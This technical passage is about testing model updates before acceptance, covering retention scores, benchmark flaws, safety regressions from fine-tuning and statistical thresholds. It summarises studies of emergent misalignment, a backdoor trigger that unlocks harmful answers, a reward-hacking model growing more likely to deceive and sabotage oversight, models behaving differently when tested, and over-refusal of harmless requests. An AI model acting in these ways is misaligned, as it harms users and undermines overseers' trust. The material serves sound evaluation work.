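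The researchers combine the test scores before calculating the retention rate, which gives tests with high scores more influence. Suppose a model scores 80 on general knowledge, 90 on mathematics and 5 on obscure facts, and an update halves the last score to 2.5. With equal weights, the average falls from 58.3 to 57.5, a retention rate of 98.6%. Calculating the rate for each test and then averaging would give 83.3%. The paper also reports the raw scores, and a gate should use those.

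In the experiments on suppressing knowledge, the researchers trained models to stop answering questions about particular people and other entities. Scores on neighbouring topics fell by roughly 9 to 20 points, while accuracy on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, fell by only 0.1 to 3.3 points. A gate with BBH as its anchor suite and a margin of 5 points would have accepted all of these updates, so the operator needs tests close to the subject of the update as well as broad ones.

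### GUARD's rule for trading gains against losses

*GUARD* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) takes a middle course between ignoring individual losses and forbidding them. Its system improves an AI agent by editing the agent's prompts, stored notes and rules for using tools, without changing the model's weights. Before each task, a model turns the instructions into a checklist. Software checks and a model's review of the finished work then produce a score from 0 to 100, without access to a reference answer.

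Let $S_q(W)$ be the agent's score on task $q$ with its current instructions $W$, and $S_q(W')$ its score with the edited ones. Over $n$ tasks, the basic rule accepts the edit if

$$\bar S(W') - \bar S(W) > \frac{1}{n}\sum_{q\,:\,S_q(W') < S_q(W)}\bigl(S_q(W)-S_q(W')\bigr).$$

The left side is the average improvement, and the right side is the total loss on the tasks that got worse, divided by the number of tasks, $n$. If the gains add up to $G$ and the losses to $L$, the rule becomes $(G-L)/n > L/n$, or $G > 2L$. Losses count twice because they also lower the average on the left. The 100-question candidate with 8 gains and 6 losses would therefore fail, since it would need at least 13 gains to offset 6 losses.

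In the full rule, drops smaller than a noise threshold count only once, and an operator can cap the number of tasks that may get worse. If the cap is zero, no task may drop by more than the threshold. With a higher cap, enough gains on minor tasks can offset a loss on an important one, because all tasks carry equal weight.

The clearest evidence for the gate comes from a test that removed it. On 236 workplace tasks in five areas, the full system scored 66.46%, less than one point above the unedited agent's 65.81%. Removing the gate lowered the score by about ten points, to 56.11%, and three of the five areas got worse.

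Other results look stronger but provide less evidence about the gate. On 43 calendar tasks, the agent improved from 71.91% to 80.80%. The higher score came from the last of five configurations the researchers ran on the same test questions, and the five averaged 77.09%. The whole gain came from one early edit, and the gate accepted no later ones. On a benchmark of memory across sessions, the gate accepted all 24 edits, so that experiment could not show whether it rejects bad ones.

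The researchers also report that all 19 edits accepted after rerunning the tasks left the agent scoring at least as high as the unedited agent on held-out tests, and 15 left it scoring higher. They did not compare each edited version with the one it replaced, so an edit that undid part of an earlier gain could still count as a success. Their proof that accepted edits never lower the score follows directly from the rule that an edit must raise the average to be accepted, and it applies only to the system's own review of the tasks used by the gate. The researchers acknowledge that their statistical bound for the expected score is too loose to certify anything at the test sizes they used.

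### Faulty test items

A measured loss can also come from a faulty test. In SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix 500 problems from real software projects, and test programs check each fix. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems. At least 59.4% of them had flawed test cases that rejected correct solutions (The Decoder, *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*; Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*, September 2026). That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, so flawed tests are probably less common among the rest.

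Comparing two models on the same items removes some of the harm from faulty tests. A test that wrongly rejects both models' solutions lowers both scores equally and does not affect the difference. But if the incumbent's fix happens to match what the test expects and the candidate's equally good fix does not, the gate records a negative flip although nothing has broken. In the reverse case, it records a gain although nothing has improved. An operator can check for these errors by reading only the items on which the models disagree, 14 in the earlier example. The reviewer should read the gains as well as the losses, preferably without knowing which model wrote which answer, because excusing only the losses would favour acceptance.

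OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. A model can still reproduce memorised solutions after an update weakens its ability to write new ones, so its score can stay high despite the loss.

Some tests instead accept wrong answers. Schröder's system originally accepted a repair if the test command finished without reporting an error, so a test suite that ran no tests could pass. The current version can require a report showing that every expected test ran and passed, but only for commands that list the expected tests.

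After a large correction to a test suite, the operator has to retest the incumbent, because its old score can no longer be used to judge a new candidate. For example, Epoch AI's June 2026 revision of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics, addressed errors in 42% of its problems, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

### Saturated benchmarks

A benchmark is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right. FrontierMath's hardest tier is a recent case. The best score was about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, scored 97.6% on the 43 problems of the corrected version, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

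A saturated test detects moderate losses poorly because most of its problems are well within the model's ability. Suppose an update halves a model's odds of solving each problem, and all problems are equally hard. A model that started at 50% would fall to 33%, a drop of 17 points, but one that started at 97.6% would fall only to 95.3%. On a 43-problem test, that smaller drop is about one more wrong answer, so the gate would have to reject candidates over a single additional error or miss the loss. Chance variation also shrinks near the top of the scale, but only by a factor of about three, while the drop shrinks by a factor of seven.

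The test can still catch severe damage, since a collapsed model would fail problems that the incumbent solves reliably. A test that is too hard also hides losses. Schröder's base model correctly answered only 12 questions on an 889-question exam built from its own failures, so the exam could show at most 12 lost answers after the first update, however much damage the update did.

The best questions for detecting a general decline are those the incumbent gets right some of the time, and the set of such questions changes as the model improves. But an anchor suite has to stay the same so that scores can be compared across updates. The operator can keep the old suite, add a harder one, and run both the incumbent and a saved early version on the new questions before the next candidate arrives.

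## Testing for lost safety

An update can make a model behave less safely without changing what it can do, so a capability test can miss the loss. *SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model with 7 billion weights, on medicine, then law, then programming. The model's score on MMLU, a broad general-knowledge test, fell only from 46.1 to 44.8. Its safety score, an average of tests for refusals, truthfulness and social bias, fell from 91.4 to 43.6. A gate that checked only MMLU and allowed a 2-point drop would have accepted the final model.

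### Harmless data that weakens refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when the training data contains nothing harmful. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat for one pass over public collections of ordinary instructions and answers, then gave each model 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 uses that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated the responses from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share that received a 5.

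| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | 0% | 18.8% |

Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning consistently got worse responses than the other categories, so a gate should check each category as well as the total. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally increased the damage. Mixing 500 safety examples into the Alpaca data reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 31.8% to 19.7%, still far above the original 5.5%, and using 1,000 examples did no better.

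Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten deliberately harmful examples raised its rate of harmful responses from 1.8% to 88.8% and cost less than $0.20. A system that learns from user conversations could take in that many by accident. Qi and colleagues recommend testing models after fine-tuning and withholding any that fail, which amounts to an update gate for safety.

Later studies find similar damage with other kinds of data. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports it after training on school mathematics, sentiment classification and code, and *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports it after training models to reason about mathematics or programming. In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), task accuracy generally kept rising with more passes over the data while safety kept falling. Qi and colleagues, however, found that extra passes over Alpaca did not necessarily raise the harmfulness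 rate. Either way, an operator who keeps the checkpoint with the best task score has no assurance that it is also safe.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that narrow training can also make a model malicious on unrelated subjects, an effect they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, and the model then gave dangerous medical advice and praised Nazis. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Betley and colleagues got misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions, but in only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The same model could therefore pass or fail a 10% limit depending on which questions were used.

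The researchers trained another model on the same insecure code, but in this data the users said they needed it for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, which suggests that the misaligned model had learned from the apparent intent behind the code rather than from the code itself.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reproduced the effect with incorrect advice on subjects including health, law and car maintenance. Correct advice on the same subjects did not cause it. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, and subtle errors are also harder for an operator to filter out of training data. Rewarding bad answers in reinforcement learning also produced the effect. The researchers also trained a model that exploited flaws in the scoring of real programming tasks.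 It did not become broadly misaligned, but it became more likely to deceive and to sabotage oversight.

A refusal test can miss this kind of damage because many of the questions that reveal it are innocent. When asked for quick ways to make money, for example, a model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank. Asking the model about itself is also unreliable. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) found that some fine-tuned models produced harmful answers while identifying themselves as aligned.

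### Safety after each of several updates

Most of this work tests a model once, after one round of training. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) followed two open models through three updates on code, German-language summaries and science questions, in all six possible orders. Each update used 5,000 examples and a low-rank adapter, which the researchers merged into the model before the next update. After every update, they gave the model 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, and a second model judged the answers. The table gives the percentage of requests the model complied with, originally and after each update.

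| Order of updates | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Code, summaries, science | 5.8 → 30.4 → 30.4 → 43.3 | 52.1 → 59.2 → 72.5 → 76.2 |
| Science, summaries, code | 5.8 → 10.4 → 22.1 → 19.6 | 52.1 → 65.4 → 72.9 → 57.9 |
| Summaries, code, science | 5.8 → 28.7 → 30.4 → 52.1 | 52.1 → 68.3 → 66.2 → 74.6 |
| Code, science, summaries | 5.8 → 30.4 → 34.6 → 33.8 | 52.1 → 59.2 → 75.0 → 73.8 |
| Summaries, science, code | 5.8 → 28.7 → 38.8 → 24.6 | 52.1 → 68.3 → 75.8 → 67.1 |
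| Science, code, summaries | 5.8 → 10.4 → 22.1 → 27.9 | 52.1 → 65.4 → 62.5 → 62.5 |

The model was less safe at the end of every sequence than at the start. The final rate averaged 33.5% for Llama and 68.7% for Mistral. The rate for a third model, Gemma-2-9B, rose less, from 2.1% to an average of 8.5%. Repeating the first order with three random seeds changed the final rates by only a few percentage points.

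The science update raised Llama's rate by less than 5 points when it came first, but by 13 or 22 points when it came last. The gate therefore has to test the candidate itself, because an operator who tried the science data on the original model and approved it would have learned little about its effect two updates later.

The Mistral results show two weaknesses of comparing a candidate only with the incumbent. In the second order, the code update reduced harmful compliance from 72.9% to 57.9%. That would count as a large improvement, although the model was still less safe than the original. The original itself complied with 52.1% of harmful requests, so even a candidate that matched it would be unsafe. A safety check therefore also needs an absolute limit on harmful compliance.

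Guo and colleagues followed Llama-2-7B-Chat over more updates. With ordinary fine-tuning, its safety score fell from 91.4 to 78.3, 61.5, 43.6, 32.7 and 24.9 over five updates. Unlike Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, they found that the order of updates hardly mattered, with final scores after three updates between 40.5 and 44.9. The two studies used different models, training data and measures. Guo and colleagues' score is harder to interpret because it averages three scores, including one for truthfulness, and doesn't show how much of the fall came from refusals. The starting value also looks odd, because three scores out of 100 can average 91.4 only if each is at least 74.2, which is a high truthfulness score for a model of this size and age.

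In the same study, Guo and colleagues tested a system that checks safety after every update by giving the model 200 harmful requests. If the refusal rate falls below 95% of the original model's rate, the system retrains the model on safety examples and tests it again. The checks and retraining, combined with limits on which directions the weights can move during training, kept the safety score at 81.6 after five updates.

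Models that produce their own training data can lose safety too. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) trained models with 7 billion weights for 200 steps on programming problems the models invented themselves, without supplying any data. They tested the models on HarmBench every ten steps and found a clear downward trend in the share of safe responses.

### What a safety suite measures

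Refusing harmful requests is the easiest kind of safety to measure, but an update can damage others while leaving it intact. A suite for a general assistant would cover at least six:

| Property | What the test presents | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmful requests | A direct request, such as for malware | The model helps |
| Help with harmless requests | A question that only sounds dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process | The model refuses |
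| Resistance to adversarial prompts | A harmful request with added text designed to defeat refusals | The model helps |
| Resistance to sycophancy | A user who rejects a correct answer | The model gives in |
| Honesty | A task in which a false report would look like success | The model makes the false report |
| Staying within authorised scope | A task with access to more than it requires | The model uses access it was not given permission to use |

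Sycophancy needs its own test because it can be mistaken for helpfulness, as it was in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. Tests of scope need to have the model act rather than talk. Shao and colleagues found that a model that operates a computer clicked on phishing sites it had previously avoided after it was trained on tasks chosen from its own failures.

Test results can also depend on whether the model reasons before it answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, with a different share of subtly harmful advice in each training set. With reasoning switched on, the model's answers looked the same as those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its behaviour worsened steadily as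 the harmful share grew. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so a gate should test every setting that users will get.

Overall rates can also hide changes in which requests a model refuses, just as total accuracy can hide negative flips. *RADE* (2026) proposes counting the requests on which two successive versions choose different kinds of outcome, such as answering, refusing or carrying out an action:

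$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr_{x}\bigl[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\bigr],$$

where $g_t(x)$ is the outcome that version *t* chooses for request *x*. Unlike the negative flip rate, $D$ needs no answer key, but it can't detect a change from a good answer to a bad one, since both count as answering.

### Limits on both refusal errors

A model that refuses every request scores perfectly on harmful ones. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado show how close a real update can come to this. They repeated their training with 500 extra examples, made up of 350 harmful requests and 150 harmless ones that looked dangerous. They trained one version of the model to give the supplied refusals and helpful answers, and another to reproduce the original model's outputs on the same examples. The table gives results after three updates, averaged over three orders. The harmless requests are deliberately difficult.

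| Model and training | Complied with harmful requests | Refused harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, original | 52.1% | 13.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 69.6% | 3.9% |
| With supplied answers | 1.0% | 66.4% |
| With the original model's outputs | 46.7% | 18.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| With supplied answers | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| With the original model's outputs | 4.9% | 74.9% |

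A gate that tested only harmful requests would have selected the version of Mistral that refused two-thirds of the harmless ones. If it had tested only harmless requests, it would have accepted the fine-tuned Llama, whose refusals of those requests fell by 61 points while its compliance with harmful requests rose more than sixfold. Task scores would not have revealed these problems reliably, since every version of Mistral scored between 53.2 and 54.1 on code completion.

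These refusal rates don't apply to everyday use, because most everyday questions don't resemble harmful ones. On XSTest, an easier set of harmless requests, training on the supplied answers raised Mistral's refusals from 4.8% to 28.0%. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes the same tradeoff in ordinary safety training. The training led two models to resist more than 90% of harmful requests, but it also made them refuse more than 20% of harmless requests that looked toxic.

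Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also looked for an internal signal of safety. Earlier research had linked refusals to one direction in a model's internal state, so they measured how far training had rotated it. The direction barely changed in the Mistral version that complied with 46.7% of harmful requests, but rotated much further in the version that complied with 1.0%. A gate could not have used the rotation to choose the safer model.

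### Weighted totals and separate limits

An operator can combine the results into one number or set a limit on each. Suppose a gate gives the safety score $S$ a weight of $w$ and the task score $C$ the rest, and accepts a candidate if the total rises:

$$T = wS + (1-w)C.$$

In Guo and colleagues' experiment with three updates, $C$ rose by 24.5 points and the safety score $S$ fell by 47.8, so the total rises if the safety weight $w$ is below 0.34. An operator who gave safety a weight of 30% would have accepted a model that had lost more than half its safety score.

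There is still a reasonable case for weighted totals. A strict limit on sycophancy would reject a model that answers many more harmless questions but is slightly more sycophantic, even though that trade-off is worth making. Separate limits also cause more false rejections as their number grows. If a good candidate has a 5% chance of failing each of ten independent limits by bad luck, it has about a 40% chance of failing at least one. Choosing weights also requires the operator to state how much each kind of failure matters.

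But the operator can rarely choose those weights well, because programming accuracy and harmful compliance have no common unit. The same trade can also recur with every update, since capability usually keeps improving and each gain can offset another loss of safety. A limit on how far safety can fall below a fixed baseline caps the total loss.

An overall score can stay the same even when individual behaviours change. In a preliminary run by Kaplan, the overall score across seven dimensions of behaviour did not move, although two of them shifted clearly. These were whether a model declines resources it doesn't need and whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Kaplan then wrote new questions for these two dimensions, to avoid testing the finding on the data that had suggested it. Some methods that restrict updates in advance also set separate limits. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm,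 Fasterling and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses a separate bound for each earlier task.

Setting a limit still involves a trade, since an operator who allows 1% harmful compliance instead of 0.1% accepts more harm in return for some other benefit. But the operator makes that trade before seeing how good the candidate is. A gate can also combine the two designs by setting separate limits on severe failures, such as help with weapons, and using a weighted total to choose among the candidates that pass.

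### How many tests a rare failure requires

Some failures are serious enough that the acceptable rate is far below 1%, and a small test will usually contain none of them. If a model fails on a share $p$ of prompts, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on $p$:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

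Getting no harmful answers in 300 trials gives an upper bound of about 1% on the rate of harmful answers, and a bound of 0.1% requires about 3,000 trials. The bound is 0.9% for the 330 requests in Qi and colleagues' benchmark and 9.5% for a single category of 30 requests, so a score of zero in the malware category would be weak evidence of safety. Even a bound of 0.1% may not be enough, because if a million people a day made requests of the kind tested, up to 1,000 of them could get a harmful answer.

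Requiring zero failures also rejects many good candidates. A model that fails on 0.5% of prompts has half the failure rate that a 1% limit allows, but it passes a 300-trial test only 22% of the time. To pass 90% of the time, a model needs a true failure rate of about one in 2,850. The operator can allow one failure and still establish the 1% bound, but this takes 473 trials.

The trials also have to be independent. Kaplan tests each dimension with 30 questions in six wordings, which gives 180 prompts, but treats the question as the unit of analysis. If all six wordings of a question always passed or failed together, a run with no failures would support an upper bound of 9.5% on the failure rate, not the 1.7% that 180 independent prompts would give. Similarly, sampling 100 answers to each of eight questions gives a good estimate of the model's failure rate on those questions but little information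 about its failure rate on others.

Finally, the bound covers only prompts drawn in the same way as the test prompts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat. Even with 90% insecure code, the models gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% and 2.1% of the time, respectively. But when a system prompt asked for answers as a Python string, which resembled the training data, models trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% and 31.2% of the time.

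Dubiński and colleagues also cast doubt on two reassuring results. They found that GPT-4.1 trained on the security-course version of the code gave misaligned answers, but only when the test prompts contained similar cues. Wang and colleagues had eliminated measured misalignment with about 200 harmless examples, but Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained on 10,000 such examples could still be misaligned when a prompt hinted at code. A gate should therefore include test prompts that resemble the update's training data in subject and format.

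Repeating similar trials won't find a trigger that the operator doesn't know about. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests that ended in three particular words and to refuse them otherwise. Its harmfulness rate was 4.2% on plain requests and 63.3% with the words added. Some models can also recognise a test and behave differently in it, which more trials of the same kind would not reveal.

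The bound also applies only to the system tested, including its stored notes. Shao and colleagues added a memory of strategies from past work to a programming agent built on a model with 480 billion weights. The agent's refusal rate on requests for harmful code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, although its weights had not changed.

### Errors by an automated judge

People can't read thousands of answers after every update, so a second model usually grades them. Suppose this judge flags a share $a$ of the real failures and wrongly flags a share $b$ of the acceptable answers. If the true failure rate is $p$, the measured rate is

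$$q = ap + b(1-p).$$

When failures are rare, false alarms can outnumber correct flags. If a judge catches 90% of failures ($a = 0.9$) and wrongly flags 1% of trials without a failure ($b = 0.01$), a true failure rate of 1% is measured as 1.9%, and more than half the flags are mistakes. Even a perfectly safe model would have only a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a flag. Missed failures make the measured rate too low. If a judge catches only 70% of failures and never raises a false alarm, 300 trials with no flags support an upper bound of 1.4% on the failure rate instead of 1%.

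Published accuracy figures can make a judge look better than it would be in a gate. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, GPT-5 detected reasoning in which a model talks itself into complying, with 93.9% precision (the share of flags that were correct) and 93.0% recall (the share of real cases it flagged). If half the cases in that check were real, the false-alarm rate was about 6%. If only 1% of cases were real, the same error rates would mean that about one flag in seven was correct.

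Kaplan argues that comparing a model before and after an update avoids most of this problem, because a judge with constant errors makes them on both versions. The formula largely supports him. If $a$ and $b$ stay the same, the measured change is $(a-b)$ times the true change, so the judge understates a real change but does not show one where there is none. The argument doesn't apply to a check against an absolute limit, which depends on the measured rate itself.

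The errors may not stay constant either, since fine-tuning changes how a model writes. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) reports that software that looks for typical refusal phrases undercounts refusals by fine-tuned models, by an amount that depends on their style. A candidate that refuses as often as the incumbent, but in different words, would then appear less safe. The study used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge instead, which should handle new wording better but can make systematic errors of its own. An operator can measure these errors by having people grade a random sample of answers from both versions, including some that the judge did not flag.

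## Setting thresholds when scores are noisy

The simplest threshold rule is to accept any candidate that scores higher than the incumbent. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) says that nearly every AI agent that rewrites its own instructions uses this rule. When the test is small, the decision depends heavily on chance.

If a model answers a share $s$ of $n$ independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

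$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}},$$

as Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out. With 40 questions and 50% accuracy, that is 7.9 percentage points, so a model whose true accuracy is 50% will often score 42% or 58%. Giving both models the same 40 questions helps, because a question that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. Suppose they differ in correctness on 10% of questions. The standard error of the difference is then 5 points, and the simple rule works like this:

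| Candidate's true accuracy | Chance that it scores higher on 40 questions |
|---|---|
| 2 points above the incumbent's | 56% |
| Equal to the incumbent's | 40% |
| 2 points below the incumbent's | 25% |

The rule also makes the gains it accepts look larger than they are. One question out of 40 is worth 2.5 points, so a candidate with a true gain of 1 point passes only if its measured gain is at least 2.5 points. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) reports that one version of a search agent with 4 billion weights scored 66.7% on about 36 trivia questions and 55.6% on a later test with 500.

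### Tests for improvement and for damage

Let $\delta$ be the candidate's true score minus the incumbent's, and $d$ the measured difference. An improvement test presumes that $\delta$ is zero or negative and accepts the candidate only if the data make that implausible. A non-inferiority test presumes that the candidate is worse by at least the margin $m$. With a 5% risk of false acceptance, the two conditions are

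$$d - 1.645\,\mathrm{SE} > 0 \quad\text{(improvement)}, \qquad d - 1.645\,\mathrm{SE} > -m \quad\text{(non-inferiority)}.$$

The improvement test suits the skill that the update is meant to teach, while the non-inferiority test suits abilities that the model should retain. Training on product specifications isn't expected to improve a model's French, for example, so a gate that required a significant improvement in French would reject nearly every update.

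Another rule is to accept the candidate unless a test finds significant damage. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) presents such a test for models that have been compressed or sped up. The test works like the sign test in Schröder's release gate, with wins and losses swapped. In one case, it showed that a drop of only 0.79 points in Llama-3.1 8B was very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.000017).

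Rejecting a candidate only when it scores significantly worse than the incumbent is a good way to detect damage but a poor rule for accepting updates, because a worse candidate passes more easily when the test has fewer questions. With 100 questions and 10% disagreement, a candidate that is truly 5 points worse would pass more than half the time. A non-inferiority test accepts a candidate only if the results show that it is worse by less than a set margin. On the same 100 questions with a margin of 5 points, the candidate would have to score at least one point higher than the incumbent to pass. An operator who finds this too strict needs a larger test suite or a wider margin.

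Many gates compare the measured difference with the margin without allowing for error. A candidate whose true loss equals the margin then passes about half the time. This may be acceptable for a minor ability if the operator knows the margin isn't a firm limit.

*Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds of test in one gate. Its agent repairs computer programs using short written instructions, which it revises while its weights stay fixed. To be accepted, a new instruction must produce a change in score whose lower confidence bound is above zero on private tests of the current type of task. On the other checks, which include earlier types of task, the lower bound can be at most 2 points below zero.

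The bounds come from resampling the test tasks, and a group may contain only four. If none of the four gets worse, at least three must improve to pass the first condition, because with two gains and two ties, 6% of resamples contain no gain. A clear loss on one of the four tasks, with no change on the others, fails the second condition, so the 2-point tolerance permits almost no losses in practice.

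### How many questions a 2-point gain requires

Suppose a candidate is truly 2 points better than the incumbent on the target skill. The operator wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a candidate with no gain, and an 80% chance (the test's power) of accepting this one. For each question, let $X_i$ be 1 if only the candidate answers correctly, −1 if only the incumbent does, and 0 otherwise. The measured difference is the average of the $X_i$.

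Hoeffding's inequality gives an answer without any assumption about how often the models disagree. For $n$ independent values between −1 and 1 with mean $\delta$,

$$\Pr\bigl(\bar X - \delta \ge t\bigr) \le e^{-nt^2/2},$$

and the same bound holds for errors in the other direction. Let $c$ be the gain that the gate requires. To keep false acceptance at 5%, set $e^{-nc^2/2} = 0.05$, which gives $c = \sqrt{2\ln 20/n}$. To keep the chance of missing the true gain at 20%, set $e^{-n(0.02-c)^2/2} = 0.20$, which gives $0.02 - c = \sqrt{2\ln 5/n}$. Adding the two equations eliminates $c$:

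$$0.02 = \frac{\sqrt{2\ln 20}+\sqrt{2\ln 5}}{\sqrt n} = \frac{4.242}{\sqrt n}, \qquad n \approx 45{,}000.$$

Few operators have 45,000 test questions on one skill. A normal approximation needs far fewer because it uses the rate of disagreement. If a share $p$ of the answers change between right and wrong, Kübler and colleagues show that the variance of $X_i$ is $p - \delta^2$. With 10% of answers changing and a true gain of 2 points, the candidate wins on 6% of questions and loses on 4%, so the variance is 0.10 − 0.0004 = 0.0996. The threshold lies 1.645 standard errors above zero, and the true gain has to lie another 0.842 standard errors above the threshold for the candidate to pass 80% of the time:

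$$0.02 = (1.645+0.842)\sqrt{\frac{0.0996}{n}}, \qquad n = \frac{2.487^2 \times 0.0996}{0.02^2} \approx 1{,}540.$$

On a test of this size, about 154 answers would change, and the candidate would need at least 21 more wins than losses. It would typically get about 92 wins and 62 losses.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a figure 29 times larger mainly because it allows for the worst case, in which every answer changes. This accounts for a factor of ten, and looser bounds on rare errors account for the rest. But its guarantee holds for any test size and any rate of disagreement. The normal approximation is reasonable with 154 changed answers but unreliable with ten, where an exact sign test is better.

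The 10% rate is what Kübler and colleagues give as typical for compressed models with about 50% accuracy. A consolidation step could change more answers or fewer. In Schröder's experiments, two models trained on identical data with different random seeds disagreed on about 6% of an exam. The required number of questions is roughly proportional to this rate and to the inverse square of the gain:

| True gain | 5% of answers change | 10% change | 20% change |
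|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 340 | 680 | 1,370 |
| 2 points | 770 | 1,540 | 3,090 |
| 1 point | 3,090 | 6,180 | 12,360 |

If each model answered its own random set of questions, each set would need about 7,700 questions to detect the same 2-point gain at 50% accuracy. Comparing total scores as if they came from separate tests also discards the question-by-question comparison between models. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing models, warns that a 2-point gap on a few thousand questions is often within the noise.

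Non-inferiority tests need similar numbers of questions. With a margin of 2 points and 10% of answers changing, an undamaged candidate needs about 1,550 questions to pass 80% of the time. A candidate that is truly 1 point worse is also within the margin, but it needs about 6,180 questions to pass just as often because it is only 1 point from the limit.

Kübler and colleagues suggest saving computation by dropping questions whose answers are unlikely to change, since questions that both models get right or both get wrong add nothing to the comparison. They cut MMLU-Pro by almost half while keeping most of the questions that flipped. Dropping questions is riskier in an update gate, because compression mostly changes answers that were already close calls, while a consolidation step can overwrite a fact that the incumbent gave with high confidence. An operator who had dropped the questions that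 test that fact would miss the damage.

### When the error bars are too small

All these calculations assume independent questions. Reading tests break this assumption because they have several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. Miller measured the effect on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The ordinary formula gave a standard error of 0.44 points, and a formula that accounted for the grouping of questions by passage gave 1.34. The test was about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions. The remedy is to treat each passage, with all its questions, as the unit that varies.

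A model can also give different answers to the same question, because most systems choose words partly at random. Miller recommends asking each question several times and averaging the results. In an example where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, two answers per question reduce the variance of the score by a third and four reduce it by half. More repeats can't reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the remaining variance comes from the choice of questions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites another of Miller's examples, in which more answers per question reduced the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

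Miller advises against reducing noise by turning off the model's randomness. A model that answers a question correctly 60% of the time would then always get it right, and one that succeeds 40% of the time would always get it wrong. The variation would be between questions instead of between repeated answers to the same question, so repeats couldn't reduce it. The gate would also test the model in a setting that users may never get. Some randomness would remain anyway, because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and on which other requests they process at the same time. Kübler and colleagues note that this can change a model's answers even in its most deterministic setting.

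An operator can check the error bars by comparing the incumbent with itself. Kaplan includes this null test and also sets in advance how large a difference counts as negligible. If a gate with a nominal 5% error rate reports an improvement in 15% of these comparisons, its standard errors are too small. This problem may be common. Kaplan cites a 2026 study in which Messing found that the standard errors in typical language model evaluations were 40 to 60% too small. With standard errors that small, the actual risk of false acceptance is 16 to 25% when the nominal risk is 5%.

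### PACE: betting on the changed answers

The sample sizes above are fixed in advance, but the operator can often identify a very good or very bad candidate sooner. Stopping an ordinary test as soon as the result looks significant raises the error rate, because each additional look is another opportunity for a result to appear significant by chance. PACE, a test published in June 2026 by independent researcher ZayxShawn, allows the operator to look after every question.

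The procedure works like a series of bets that the candidate is better:

1. Set the evidence $E$ to 1.
2. Give the incumbent and the candidate the same question. If both are right or both are wrong, go on to the next question.
3. If only the candidate is right, multiply $E$ by 1.5. If only the incumbent is right, multiply $E$ by 0.5.
4. Accept the candidate as soon as $E$ reaches 20. If the questions run out first, reject it.

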